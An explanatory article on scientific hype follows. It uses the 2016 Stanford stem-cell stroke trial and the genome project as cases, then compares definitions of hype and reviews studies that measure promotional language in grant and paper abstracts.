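# Hype in Science and How It Is Measured, from Medicine and Quantum Technology to AI

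## What are people objecting to when they call science hyped?

Hype in science is communication that presents research as more certain, important or promising than the evidence warrants, though scholars disagree about the exact definition. It appears in grant applications, papers, press releases, news stories and company announcements, and people have complained of it in fields as different as nutrition, nanotechnology, stem-cell medicine and artificial intelligence. Critics who complain of hype are rarely alleging that somebody invented data, which is fraud and has its own rules. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) treats hype as a fault in how people communicate science. It can occur when the study is sound, when nobody means to deceive, and even when every sentence is true.

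### A trial in 18 stroke patients

In June 2016 the journal *Stroke* published the results of a small trial of a stem-cell treatment. Surgeons at Stanford and the University of Pittsburgh had drilled a small hole in the skull of each of 18 people disabled by a stroke and injected modified bone-marrow cells from donors around the damaged part of the brain. The patients had had their strokes six months to three years earlier, and neurologists generally expected little further recovery after the first six months. The trial mainly tested whether the procedure was safe. A year later, the patients' scores on the movement part of the Fugl-Meyer test, a standard measure of recovery from stroke, had risen by an average of 11.4 points. The *Washington Post* ran the story under the headline "Stanford researchers 'stunned' by stem cell experiment that helped stroke patient walk".

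Much of the coverage was accurate. As Intemann notes, the *Post* article gave the number of patients and explained that the trial could test only safety. Gary Steinberg, the neurosurgeon who led the trial, warned against "overselling" the results. He also described a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again, and there is no reason to doubt his account.

The trial could not show that the cells "helped", because all 18 patients received them and the researchers had no untreated group for comparison. They could not separate the effect of the cells from that of the operation, the patients' hopes, or recovery that would have happened anyway. Stanford Magazine's *Therapy Worked. But How?* (2016) stated that nobody knew what part, if any, the cells had played. Steinberg felt certain that the gains were too large to be a placebo effect. S. Thomas Carmichael, a neurologist at UCLA, was more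 cautious, saying that many treatments for brain disease had seemed to work in a small early trial and then failed in a larger one. He still thought the study was valuable because it helped to refute the belief that stroke patients stop improving after six months.

Stanford's own press release went further than the newspaper article. According to Goldman (2016), in *Stem cells shown safe, beneficial for chronic stroke patients*, the injections "proved not only safe but effective in restoring motor function". A few paragraphs down, Steinberg cautions that this was "just a single trial, and a small one". Goldman left out that the patients had shown no change on the modified Rankin Scale, which grades overall disability. He also wrote that the procedure had caused no life-threatening adverse effects. That is hard to square with Intemann's account, in which six of the 18 patients had serious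 adverse events. One was a bleed inside the skull that the investigators classed as definitely due to the treatment, and another a life-threatening seizure that was probably due to the procedure. (The investigators blamed none of the six on the cells themselves, and all six resolved.)

Intemann objects that a reader who does not know how clinical trials work would conclude from all this that there was more and better evidence for the treatment than there was, and would underrate the risks. Boggs used more exact wording in *Stroke Outcomes Improve After Mesenchymal Stem Cell Transplantation*, a Reuters Health report on the same trial. He wrote that the transplant "is associated with improved clinical outcomes", which does not claim that the transplant caused the improvement.

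Researchers next tested the cells properly, in a randomised trial. In such a trial, they assign patients to the treatment or to a comparison group by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the treatment. They also name a primary outcome in advance, the one measure by which they will judge success. SanBio (2019), the company that made the cells, reported on a trial that randomised 163 stroke patients to one of two doses or to sham surgery. The primary outcome was the share of patients who gained at least 10 points on the movement scale within six months. The average gain in the first trial had been slightly more than 10 points. The patients who received cells did not do significantly better than those who had sham surgery.

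In a question-and-answer sheet soon afterwards, SanBio (2019) acknowledged the "enormous expectations" of patients and their families. For years after the story ran, the stem-cell blogger behind *Stem cells for stroke hype awardee 10 years ago now tells a cautionary tale* (2026) heard from stroke patients asking about the cure. The blogger calls the original idea a reasonable hypothesis. It was worth testing, but it was a mistake to tell people in 2016 that the answer was already known.

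### Who gains from a stronger claim

Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian scholar of health law, and Celeste Condit, who studies how people communicate about genetics, argued in 2012 that hype has many sources, an account Caulfield repeats in *Spinning the Genome* (2018). A claim passes through many people on its way to the public, in what he calls a "hype pipeline", and nearly all of them benefit if the claim is strong. The pressures are ordinary: competition for research money, the need to publish, and the expectation that science will yield products. Yet when Caulfield asks people who is to blame for hype, they almost always name the media.

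Hype starts with the grant application. Applicants know that their rivals will promise a great deal, so a modest proposal risks losing the funding. Caulfield cites a 2017 study in which Chubb and Watermeyer anonymously interviewed senior academics about the statements on future impact that funders require. Some called their own predictions "charades" and "made-up stories". Whole fields compete in the same way. A well-known geneticist once told Caulfield to stop criticising personalised medicine, or the money would go to stem cells. The Wilson Quarterly's *Great Expectations* recounts that after the *New York Times* warned readers in 1980 not to expect quick miracles from interferon, then a new hope against cancer, researchers complained that such doubts would hurt their funding.

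The paper comes next, and most journals put it through peer review, in which other specialists read the manuscript and advise the editor on whether to publish it. Many authors also post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before that review. Apart from the title, people most often read the abstract, the short summary at the top, so a strong sentence has the most effect there. Each reference to the work in a later paper counts as a citation, and universities use citations as a rough measure of influence. A career can depend on such counts. Tenure files often list the number of a researcher's papers, the standing of the journals and the grant money raised, according to *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole*. A researcher who fails to get tenure may have to leave the university or even the field.

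The university's press office usually writes the press release, with varying amounts of help from the scientists. Newspaper coverage raises the university's profile, which helps it with governments and private donors. Press officers do not see themselves as exaggerating. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* (Samuel, Williams and Gardner, 2017) reports a small set of interviews with press officers, who judged a release by its accuracy and its caveats and regarded lively language as a way to interest journalists. This helps to explain how a text like Goldman's can contain both "effective" and a warning about the size of the trial, since the warning meets the press officers' standard.

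News outlets gain readers from hype. Editors write headlines to get clicks, and the reporter who knows the caveats often has no say. Some selection is unavoidable, and picking one finding out of a hundred already tells readers that it matters more than the rest. In Making Science Public's *Hype, honesty and trust*, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, quotes the science writer Tim Radford: "I select, therefore I hype." Nerlich calls this honest hype, and it would be odd to count it as a fault.

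Politicians and investors hear these claims and also make new ones. A government that has paid for research wants to announce cures and economic growth. In *The commercialization of university-based research*, Caulfield and Ogbogu (2015) say the demand for quick, marketable results probably adds to hype, though they present this as a plausible inference, not something they measured. For a young company, early enthusiasm can decide whether there will be another trial. SanBio paid for the 2016 stroke trial and helped design it. Investors had evidently invested heavily in the expectation that the cells would work, because when the larger trial failed, SanBio's shares fell by a quarter and those of its partner Sumitomo Dainippon by nearly 20% (The Pharma Letter, *Japanese firms suffer heavy setback after weak Phase IIb data*, 2019).

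Goldman's press release served several of these interests at once. It promoted Stanford's work, praised a company's product, and gave an email address for patients who wanted to join the next trial, which Steinberg was also leading. This could have happened without anyone planning it. Caulfield thinks most hype comes from small pressures and little of it from deliberate lying.

He adds that few forces, if any, hold the message back, because everyone involved benefits in the short term. The stroke case suggests this is a bit too gloomy. Steinberg also led the randomised trial, and the company that stood to lose most helped to run it and announced the failure. But the correction took two and a half years, and the original headline could circulate in the meantime.

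### The genetic revolutions

Caulfield's longest-running example is genetics. In the 1980s, scientists lobbying for the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, promised politicians that revolutionary technologies and cures would come soon. Francis Collins, who directed the project, called it "the most important organized scientific effort that humankind has ever attempted". When the first draft was ready in June 2000, President Clinton promised a revolution in how doctors diagnose, prevent and treat "most, if not all, human diseases". Collins said genetic diagnosis of diseases would arrive within ten years. Both statements appear in phylogenomics.me's *Some history of hype regarding the human genome project and genomics*.

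Caulfield is interested in how the promise of a genetic revolution changed. At first the promise was gene therapy, the repair or replacement of faulty genes. Then it was the discovery of single genes that strongly predict disease and that doctors could act on. After that it was personalised medicine, in which doctors fit treatment to each patient's genes. Each time the results fell short of the forecast, advocates redefined the revolution and postponed it by a few years. *Science communication in transition* (Bubela, 2006) reports that Caulfield described a "cycle of hype" around the genome project, in which scientists, the media and the public all took part. According to UNC Lineberger's summary, *Promise of genomics research needs a realistic view*, a 2011 article by Caulfield, James Evans and others, "Deflating the Genomic Bubble", blamed market forces, uncritical enthusiasm and impatience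 for applications.

Progress Educational Trust's *No evidence of media genohype* describes an early study in which 82% of newspaper articles on genetic research contained no significant scientific or technical error, yet 85% reported only the possible benefits. Whether that amounts to hype depends on how large the risks were, which a count of articles doesn't measure. But the pattern is the same as in the stroke story, where accurate statements add up to an overly optimistic picture. Commenting on the study, Condit warned that reporters will print optimistic forecasts if scientists offer them, and that the public may later see broken promises.

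One of the genome project's leaders, who directed the Broad Institute, a large genetics centre in Massachusetts, answered the question of whether genomic medicine was overhyped with "a clear yes — and a resounding no", in BioSpace's *Hype Vs. Hope In Medical Research*. Both answers can be true, because Caulfield's own complaint is that the changes never came to the extent that enthusiasts had foreseen, which leaves room for a good deal of real progress. Clinton's sentence also had no date in it, so nobody can quite show that it failed. Collins's timetable was more useful because it could be proved wrong.

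### Bold, overstated or wrong

People who call a claim hype may mean that its wording is bold, that its wording is bolder than the evidence supports, or that what it promised did not come true. Each complaint needs a different kind of checking.

Bold wording can be identified from the text alone. "Stunned" is an example, as is Steinberg's "unprecedented". A program can count such words in a million papers, but counting them does not establish whether the evidence justified them.

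It is harder to judge whether the wording is bolder than the evidence, because that requires knowing what good evidence looks like in the field. In medicine it is usually a randomised trial with a primary outcome fixed beforehand. Researchers in artificial intelligence compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring. Many of these systems are now large language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next in text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. A high score is evidence about the problems in the benchmark, and a claim about "reasoning" or "medicine" in general needs further evidence. In quantum computing the basic unit of information is the qubit, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, unlike an ordinary bit. Qubits are prone to error, so a company that announces a record number of them has not yet shown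 that its machine can do anything useful. Mathematics can offer some of the strongest evidence in the form of a machine-checked proof, which is written in a formal language so that a computer can verify every step. "We have proved it" is then a fair claim, provided that the formal statement matches what the announcement describes. A scientist who writes "may suggest" about a result that strong is underclaiming.

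Whether a promise later comes true does not settle whether its wording was fair when it was written. If the 2019 stroke trial had succeeded, the word "effective" in the 2016 press release would still have rested on 18 patients and no comparison group. Steinberg also said at the time, "If this treatment really works for that huge population, it has great potential." That sentence was fair, even though the treatment later failed its test.

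SanBio also tested the cells in people with lasting movement problems after a head injury, in a randomised trial that compared 46 patients who received cells with 15 who had sham surgery. At 24 weeks the treated patients had improved more. Japan's drug regulator, the PMDA, found "a certain level of efficacy" in its *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024), but called the data limited and noted that the gap between the groups had narrowed by week 48. Japan approved the product for brain injury in July 2024, on condition that SanBio follow every patient treated, and Pharma Japan reported its launch in May 2026. The approval lasts seven years, and SanBio must apply again with better evidence before it expires. The brain injury results don't support the 2016 headline, which was about stroke.

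## How should scientific hype be defined?

Whether the 2016 stroke headline was hype depends partly on the definition. It counts as hype if the term means extravagant language, because it used the word "stunned", but not if hype is a kind of fraud, because there is no sign that anyone invented data. Medical researchers, linguists, philosophers and sociologists have defined the term to suit their own work, and Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023), in *Technology hype*, call the field "productive but also eclectic". So two teams can both report how common hype is but have counted different things.

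### Exaggeration, praise and deception

Caulfield defines hype as the "inappropriate exaggeration" of the state of a science or of its potential benefits. In a 2016 article that Intemann quotes, Caulfield and several colleagues listed what people exaggerate: how far the science has progressed, how certain its models or laboratory results are, and what applications it might have. His short definition does not explain when going beyond the data becomes inappropriate. A definition has to explain this because, as Intemann points out, nearly every scientific conclusion goes beyond the data behind it.

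The linguists Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, define hype as hyperbolic or subjective language that may glamorise, promote or exaggerate research. They studied grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They counted an adjective as hype if the sentence still gave the same information when they deleted it or swapped it for a more neutral one. For example, "a powerful new methodology" loses little information when shortened to "a new methodology".

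This test does not establish whether the method was actually powerful. It also misses overstatements that contain no praise. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) turns the definition into step-by-step instructions for annotators. It studies praise, in words such as "innovative" and "promising", and distinguishes this from making a claim more certain, as when "might cause cancer" becomes "causes cancer".

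Other writers treat hype as deception. According to Intemann, Steven Ray Wilson did so in a 2019 article about Theranos, a company that claimed it could run many medical tests on a single drop of blood. She replies that Theranos committed fraud by fabricating claims about what its technology could do. If hype were the same as fraud, it would not need a separate term or separate rules. *Hype in Science Communication* (Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre, 2023) nevertheless lists Intemann with Wilson among those who see hype as deception. Intemann does call hype deceptive, but she means that it tends to mislead its audience, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

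*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines hype in AI as any claim about performance, narrative about capability or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Unlike most writers on the subject, Thais specifies what counts as support. Empirical support means well-designed, reproducible research with a precisely described result that holds outside the original experiment. Theoretical support means a statistical or mathematical proof. Under this definition, it would be hype to claim that a model "understands language" because it scored high on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

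Thais's definition is strict, because a first result cannot yet have held up elsewhere and nobody can demonstrate a forecast in advance. Thais is worried about overestimation, but read literally, her definition also covers unsupported pessimism, since "a language model could never do this" is also a narrative about capability. She listed general reasoning by language models among the unsupported claims, but models have become far more capable since then, so anyone who applies her definition to that claim now has to look at current evidence.

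### Expectations and waves of attention

Sociologists of technology such as Harro van Lente, Arie Rip, Mads Borup and Kornelia Konrad have mostly written about expectations. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) quotes a definition of expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". An expectation, in this sense, is a public statement about a technology's future that implies how likely that future is. These sociologists study the effects of such statements. If enough people say that quantum computers will speed up the search for new drugs, students have a reason to enter the field and governments have a reason to pay for it. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues, 2026) cites van Lente and Rip (1998) and Borup and colleagues (2006) for the point that exaggerated expectations can also shape the direction of research.

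People tend to start calling an expectation hype after it fails, even if it was reasonable, and *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures* concludes that often only the framing separates expectation from hype. Some scholars use "hype" without implying blame. Frank Smith, quoted in Wang and Xu's *This Emerging Technology is Revolutionary!* (2025), calls it "an expectant kind of language" and denies that it has to be an inaccurate forecast. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023) places hype on a spectrum from uncertain but well-founded predictions, through speculation, to the absurd, and allows that the mildest kind can be beneficial. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, holds that hype overpromises by nature and always benefits some people while harming others.

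Part of this disagreement is only about what "hype" means. Someone who thinks NASA's hype usefully raised money for exploring Mars and someone who thinks hype is always wrong may agree on every fact about NASA. Using "expectation" for the neutral idea and "hype" for the fault is clearer.

Karami and Cramer divide expectations about quantum technology into use cases, which present the technology as the solution to a problem, and future projections, which describe milestones in its development. Either can be vague or specific. Löffler and colleagues give "faster computation" as a vague example and "simulating nitrogen fixation" as a specific one, and note that vague predictions, which are also harder to prove wrong, appeal to more people.

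Kari and colleagues made another distinction in 2023, in a study of how the Finnish newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* had covered small nuclear reactors since 2000. According to Wang and Xu, and also Löffler and colleagues, the study used "semantic" hype to mean an exaggerated or sensational tone and "discursive" hype to mean a large wave of coverage. Either can occur without the other. The idea of a wave dates back at least to 2005, when Peter Vasterman defined media hype as a news wave that starts with a single event and then reinforces itself. He left exaggeration out because he thought it was too subjective and too hard to measure. This makes his definition easier to apply, but it could also count a wave of sober, accurate stories about a new vaccine as hype.

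### When exaggeration becomes a fault

Intemann tries to explain when exaggeration is inappropriate, which Caulfield's definition does not do. She begins by naming five purposes of science communication: being accurate, being understandable, giving people information that helps them predict what will happen, arousing interest, and building trust.

Accuracy alone does not make science communication useful. In the first six months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the *New York Times* published daily updates of the total number of confirmed cases for every US state and county. These totals were of little help to someone deciding how to avoid infection, who needed to know how many cases were active, what share of tests came back positive and whether the local hospitals had room. The goals of science communication can also conflict, since a precise account may bore or confuse readers, while an exciting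 one may later reduce their trust in the scientist.

She uses the five goals to distinguish hype from misconduct. Fabricating data damages the science itself, whereas hype happens when a communicator sacrifices the other goals to generate enthusiasm. Scientists, journalists and companies can all hype research, and they can do so to different degrees.

The exaggeration may be explicit, as when a headline credits a treatment with an effect that the study could not have shown. It may also be implicit, if a writer leaves out a risk or a treatment's failure in trials and lets readers draw the wrong conclusion. But every writer leaves things out and emphasises some facts over others, so Intemann counts omission as hype only when it hides risks or invites conclusions about the benefits that the evidence doesn't support.

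Exaggeration can also be pessimistic. In 1995, news agencies reported that 60 million Americans on calcium channel blockers, a type of blood pressure drug, might be raising their risk of a heart attack by 60%. The story came from an American Heart Association press release. The release and the news reports stated the findings correctly but omitted that the risk applied mainly to people who already had heart disease, and that the studies concerned short-acting versions of the drugs at higher than normal doses. Some patients stopped taking their medicine. The sociologist Peter Weingart has used this as an example of hype. Intemann prefers to call it alarmism, which she defines as inappropriately exaggerating risks or uncertainties. She grants that the harm to readers may be similar, but says that alarmism sacrifices the other goals of communication for the sake of caution or fear, and that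 a warning may require a different amount of evidence than a promise.

Whether an exaggeration is inappropriate then depends on two value judgments. The first is how much enthusiasm suits the audience. Enthusiasm may deserve more weight in a grant application than in a newspaper, because grant reviewers are experts who can check an optimistic claim and most newspaper readers cannot. The second is how much evidence is enough. Here Intemann draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas and the idea of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. How much of that risk is tolerable depends on how bad it would be to wrongly accept the claim or wrongly reject it.

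Intemann's example of hype is hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Presidents Trump, Macron and Bolsonaro promoted against COVID-19 in 2020. They relied on a few small studies. In a French one, the researchers had not randomly assigned patients to the drug. A Chinese one had not yet been peer reviewed, and neither could show whether the drug prevented infection. Promoting the drug could do harm even though it was already in use. It had known side effects, people with lupus and rheumatoid arthritis ran short of it, some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments, and a few people overdosed. Given these harms, Intemann argues, the leaders needed much better evidence than they had.

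Bisphenol A, or BPA, is a harder case. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt was studying why eggs deteriorate with age when the eggs of her untreated control mice suddenly got worse. Someone had washed the plastic cages and water bottles with the wrong detergent, and BPA had leached out. Manufacturers were then using BPA in baby bottles. Hunt warned the public, and the plastics industry accused her of alarmism, citing studies in which BPA was toxic to people only at very high doses. Those studies had not looked at changes to cells or to the reproductive system. Hunt's evidence about humans was thin, but Intemann says she was not an alarmist if limited evidence of serious harm to infants is reason enough to sound the alarm.

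She gives no formula, but elementary decision theory has one. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *B* the loss from failing to act if it is true. Acting has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pB*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If missing a real danger to infants would be nine times as bad as changing the plastic unnecessarily, then *B* is nine times *A*, and a probability above 10% is enough to justify acting. If the losses were reversed, as they might be for a risky drug, the probability would have to be above 90%.

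The formula also shows that high stakes lower the threshold for acting without making the evidence stronger, a distinction that Intemann's discussion tends to blur. Hunt could fairly say that limited evidence was reason enough to keep BPA out of baby bottles, but not that the evidence was strong. Intemann might answer that the public wants advice and that a headline has no room for probabilities, which is often true. Still, a careful speaker can usually make the recommendation in one sentence and describe the evidence in another, and a critic can check that description without sharing the speaker's values.

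### Four test cases

Awkward cases show how much these definitions differ. Discursive hype is measured by counting news stories, so it does not distinguish between stories with different content. Semantic hype and Caulfield's definition classify these cases in much the same way.

The statement that penicillin was revolutionary is bold and true. Before penicillin there was no effective treatment for pneumonia or gonorrhoea, and Batalo and colleagues give it as an example where the word fits. Yet they instruct annotators to mark "revolutionary" as hype almost automatically, and all 50 uses in their sample of grant applications were labelled hype. One annotator had looked for justified uses of such words, but the group settled the matter in discussion. For Caulfield and Intemann the statement is not hype, because the evidence supports it. It would also pass Thais's test if she applied that test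 to medicine. It deceives nobody, and it is not an expectation, because it is about the past.

The definitions differ on whether a sincere error counts as hype. Suppose a team tests how well an AI program detects a disease on scans from several hospitals and reports the figure honestly, without promotional language or a forecast. The team later learns that a contractor had mislabelled some of the scans and that the true figure is much lower. Intemann's account would excuse the claim because it was in proportion to the evidence the team had good reason to think it had. Caulfield's would too, if "inappropriate" refers to what the team could have known. Under Thais's definition the claim is hype because nobody can reproduce the result, which seems too harsh. Sincerity would be a poor defence, though, if the team had used scans from one hospital and announced that the program worked everywhere,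 since Thais notes that such programs may fail when they move to another hospital.

News stories about platelet-rich plasma, an injection that athletes use for sports injuries, show how an omission can mislead. Caulfield and two colleagues analysed 307 articles, three-quarters of them about celebrities and sports stars. About two-thirds presented the injections as routine, and only 11.7% called them experimental, which he considers the most accurate description. Most articles never claimed scientific evidence for the treatment, but they did not mention that trials had failed to provide much. Caulfield and his colleagues call this "implicit hype", and Intemann adopts the example. A search for promotional adjectives would miss it, since "routine" is not a word of praise. It is also not fraud, unless the reporters knew they were misleading readers. Thais's phrase "capability narratives" may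 be broad enough to include it. The stories also create an expectation of recovery without stating one.

The last case is a reasonable forecast that fails. A researcher with good results from a small randomised trial gives a larger trial a 70% chance of success, but the larger trial fails. Forecasts like this one should fail three times in ten. Caulfield and Intemann have no reason to call it hype, and it contains no deception or promotional language. On a strict reading of Thais, it was hype from the start because nobody had demonstrated the result. For the sociologists, it is an expectation both before and after the trial.

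Caulfield and Intemann handle these cases best because they compare a claim with the evidence available at the time. Defining hype by the gap between a claim and its evidence keeps that comparison and makes motive, vocabulary and later success separate questions. The drawback is that someone has to judge what the evidence warrants.

### Measuring a concept that contains value judgments

If that judgment depends on values, one could object that people who try to measure hype only measure their own disapproval. Vasterman avoided the idea of exaggeration largely for this reason. Intemann does not go so far, but she doubts that some existing studies measure what they set out to measure. Many of them count how often articles mention benefits and risks. One such study found that 61.4% of North American press articles on the gene-editing method CRISPR discussed risks or uncertainties, which the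 researchers thought might support more balanced policy. Intemann was less satisfied, and saw two problems that an equal number of benefits and risks would not have fixed. Many articles raised concerns about "designer babies", a fairly speculative prospect, when unintended edits elsewhere in the genome might be a more pressing concern. And 83% of the articles dealt with medicine, although she expected agricultural uses to arrive sooner.

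The objection is only partly right, because wording can be measured. The two coders who identified hype adjectives for Millar and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Batalo and colleagues used three annotators, who at first disagreed on 119 of 550 sentences, with kappas between 0.60 and 0.78. After a discussion, the kappas rose to between 0.94 and 0.98, and the researchers discarded 13 sentences that were still in dispute. The later figures partly reflect annotators persuading one another, so the earlier ones better indicate how clear the instructions were. Agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Annotators could all mark "revolutionary" as hype in a sentence about penicillin, where the word is justified.

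Readers can also check whether a claim fits the evidence, though this takes more work. They can compare a press release with the paper and see whether it claims cause and effect from a study with no comparison group, or a benefit for people from tests only on mice. Choosing the standard involves a value judgement, for instance that only a randomised trial justifies the word "effective". Once the standard is public, anyone can apply it, and critics can see how the results change under a stricter or looser one. Economists count people in poverty in the same way, although where to draw the poverty line is partly a moral question.

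Outcomes are easy to record if the forecast has a date and a clear criterion for success. A single failed forecast reveals little, but if someone gives each of a hundred forecasts a 70% chance and only thirty come true, that person has been overstating the odds.

It is harder to settle which risks deserve a mention, what a particular audience needs, and how much evidence is enough when lives are at stake. For these questions, researchers have to state and defend their standard. Wang and Xu propose using expert consensus on how a technology's benefits compare with its risks. They knew of no study that had measured such a consensus for quantum technology, so they declined to say that the press was wrong to dwell on the benefits. Consensus is an imperfect standard because experts in a young field have a stake in its reputation, but it is better than assuming that every story should contain as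 many risks as benefits.

| Definition of hype | What to measure | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate exaggeration (Caulfield) | The gap between the claims in a text and the results and design of the study | What counts as good evidence in the field |
| Promotional language (Millar and colleagues) | How often promotional words occur, with people checking the context | The word list and the coding rules |
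| Deception or fraud (Wilson) | What the speakers knew, from records and testimony | What counts as intent |
| Unsupported claims about AI (Thais) | Whether the result holds up in replications and on new data, and whether the wording matches the test | How widely a result must hold |
| Expectations that attract people and money (van Lente, Rip, Borup, Konrad) | Dated forecasts, how specific they are, the funding that follows, and the outcome | A deadline and a criterion for success |
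| Semantic hype (Kari and colleagues) | Tone and content of coverage, which trained coders rate | The codebook |
| Discursive hype (Kari and colleagues) | The number of stories over time | The normal level of coverage |
| Exaggeration that sacrifices other goals to enthusiasm (Intemann) | Case-by-case review of claims, omissions and the likely effect on readers | The audience's needs and the cost of each kind of error |

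## Is scientific writing becoming more promotional?

Promotional language is the easiest form of hype to measure because most of the process can be automated. Researchers start with a hype lexicon, a fixed list of promotional words such as "novel" and "unprecedented". A program counts these words in each year's texts, and the researchers divide the count by the total number of words so they can compare rates across years. For example, 300 occurrences in 100,000 words is a rate of 3,000 per million.

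Dividing by text length matters because papers and abstracts have grown longer. Some researchers instead report the number of promotional words per paper, or the share of abstracts that contain at least one. Both figures tend to rise as texts get longer, even if scientists' writing style stays the same.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers choose the words. Fraser and Martin (2009), in *Marketing data*, listed adjectives they had noticed appearing more often in the scientific literature, so their list was almost bound to show an increase. They also gave "critical" and "crucial" three points each and "important" one, and admitted that these weights were arbitrary.

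### Medical abstracts since the 1970s

In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) searched the titles and abstracts in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers, for 25 positive words, including "robust", "amazing" and "promising". The share of records containing at least one of these words rose from 2.0% in 1974–1980 to 17.5% in 2014. The paper gives the increase as 880%, but the correct figure is 775%. All 25 words became more common. The study appeared in the *BMJ*'s Christmas issue, which is known for lighter pieces, and it includes a forecast that every record will contain the word "novel" by 2123.

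Vinkers and colleagues also found that negative words such as "disappointing" became more common, but much less so, going from 1.3% of records to 3.2%. The positive words rose by only 46% in published books, so their rise in scientific records was not just a change in English. The team did not correct for the length of abstracts, but argued that longer abstracts would also have contained more neutral words, which had not increased. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the neutral words included "human", "patient" and "disease", which are so common in medicine that many short records would have contained one anyway. A later study provides stronger evidence. Its abstract, which Stewart-Williams quotes in *Graph of the Day Hype in Science*, reports that positive wording in 2.3 million abstracts from psychology, biology and physics increased by more than longer texts could explain.

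Peter Sheridan Dodds, a specialist in text analysis, raised another problem in BioEd Online's *'Novel, amazing, innovative'*. Vinkers and colleagues had tracked a few handpicked words, and scientists might once have used equally positive words that later fell out of favour. Positive words can also become more common without any increase in promotion, because the subject has changed. *Has Psychology Become More Positive?* treats them as a possible sign that psychologists now study happiness and good character more than they used to.

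### Grant applications, funding calls and papers

Millar and colleagues chose which words to count more systematically in their study of 901,717 abstracts from successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used a program to compare how often each adjective occurred in 1985 and in 2020, and found 1,888 whose frequency had changed by more than chance would explain. They removed the technical ones and read sample sentences from 2020 containing the rest. They kept an adjective if they judged more than 30% of its uses promotional, which left 139.

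Of the 139 promotional adjectives, 130 had become more common, by an average of 1,378%, and nine had become less common. The share of the abstracts containing at least one of the 139 rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Adjectives as a whole were no more common than before, so promotional ones had partly replaced others.

This method does not fully answer Dodds's objection. The researchers read only sentences from 2020, so a word that applicants used often in 1985 but had since abandoned was unlikely to make the list. The list also omits words whose use stayed level. Millar and colleagues give "excellent track record" as an example of promotional writing, yet "excellent" is not one of the 139 words, presumably because applicants used it about as often in 2020 as in 1985.

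Some of the language may come from the NIH, which tells applicants that reviewers will score applications on "innovation" and "significance". In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) looked for the same adjectives in 16,495 NIH funding calls from 1992 to 2020 and found all but one of them. For 55 of the words, use in the calls correlated with use in the applications.

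In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) then examined 2.39 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded projects. Of the 139 words, 133 had become more common, by an average of 1,404%. For 114 words, the trend in the papers correlated moderately or strongly, and positively, with the trend in the applications. The researchers suggest that scientists reuse the language of their applications when they write papers. This is plausible, since an application takes weeks to write and already contains much of what a paper needs. But the team compared yearly rates rather than each paper with its own application, and two rates that both rise for 35 years will correlate whatever the reason.

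### Why the percentages are so large

It is easy to misread the 1,378% as growth in the total amount of promotional language, and other researchers have cited it that way. It is actually the average of 130 separate percentages, and rare words can have enormous ones. Suppose a lexicon has only two words:

| | Uses per million words, before | Uses per million words, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
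| Rare word | 0.1 | 2 | 1,900% |
| Common word | 200 | 400 | 100% |
| Both together | 200.1 | 402 | 101% |

The two increases average 1,000%, but a reader would see promotional words only twice as often as before. The rare word accounts for nearly all of that average but less than 1% of the extra uses.

The same thing happened with the grant applications. "Sustainable" occurred once in 1985 and had risen by 25,157% by 2020, which alone adds about 190 percentage points to the average. Words of importance, such as "key" and "crucial", rose by only 50% as a group, and words of novelty by 207%. The published increases imply that these two groups together had about 3,550 uses per million words in 1985. All 139 words together gained about 7,000 uses per million, so their total use at most tripled. It probably grew much less, because applicants in 1985 also used words from the other six groups.

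Millar and colleagues found that the total frequency of promotional words in funding calls rose by 41%, from 7,737 to 10,914 uses per million words. The frequency of "senior" rose by 1,485%.

Text length can inflate the figures as well. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, applied the 139-word lexicon to 112,916 abstracts from 1985 to 2020. The average number of promotional words per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6, a reported increase of 136%. However, adding up the rates per million words for all eight groups in the lexicon gives a rise of only about 11%, so most of the 136% must come from longer abstracts. By the same measure, words of rigour rose by 34% and words of novelty fell by 4%. "Novel" rose by 10,500%, but it did not occur in the 1985 abstracts, so the team calculated the percentage from an assumed starting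 rate of one use per million words.

### Full papers and words of caution

An abstract partly serves to advertise the paper, so the full text could show a different trend. In *'Our striking results demonstrate …'*, Hyland and Jiang (2021) searched 360 full papers from 1965, 1990 and 2015, split equally among applied linguistics, sociology, biology and electrical engineering. They looked for about 400 expressions and read every match to remove non-promotional uses, such as "significant" in its statistical sense. The number of promotional expressions per paper rose by 94%, from 65 to 126. Papers also became 63% longer, so the rate per 10,000 words rose by only 19%, from 130 to 155. In *Crucial! New!*, a summary for a wider audience, Hyland wrote that every paper had "twice as many" hypes as 50 years earlier, which is correct, but most of the increase came from papers getting longer.

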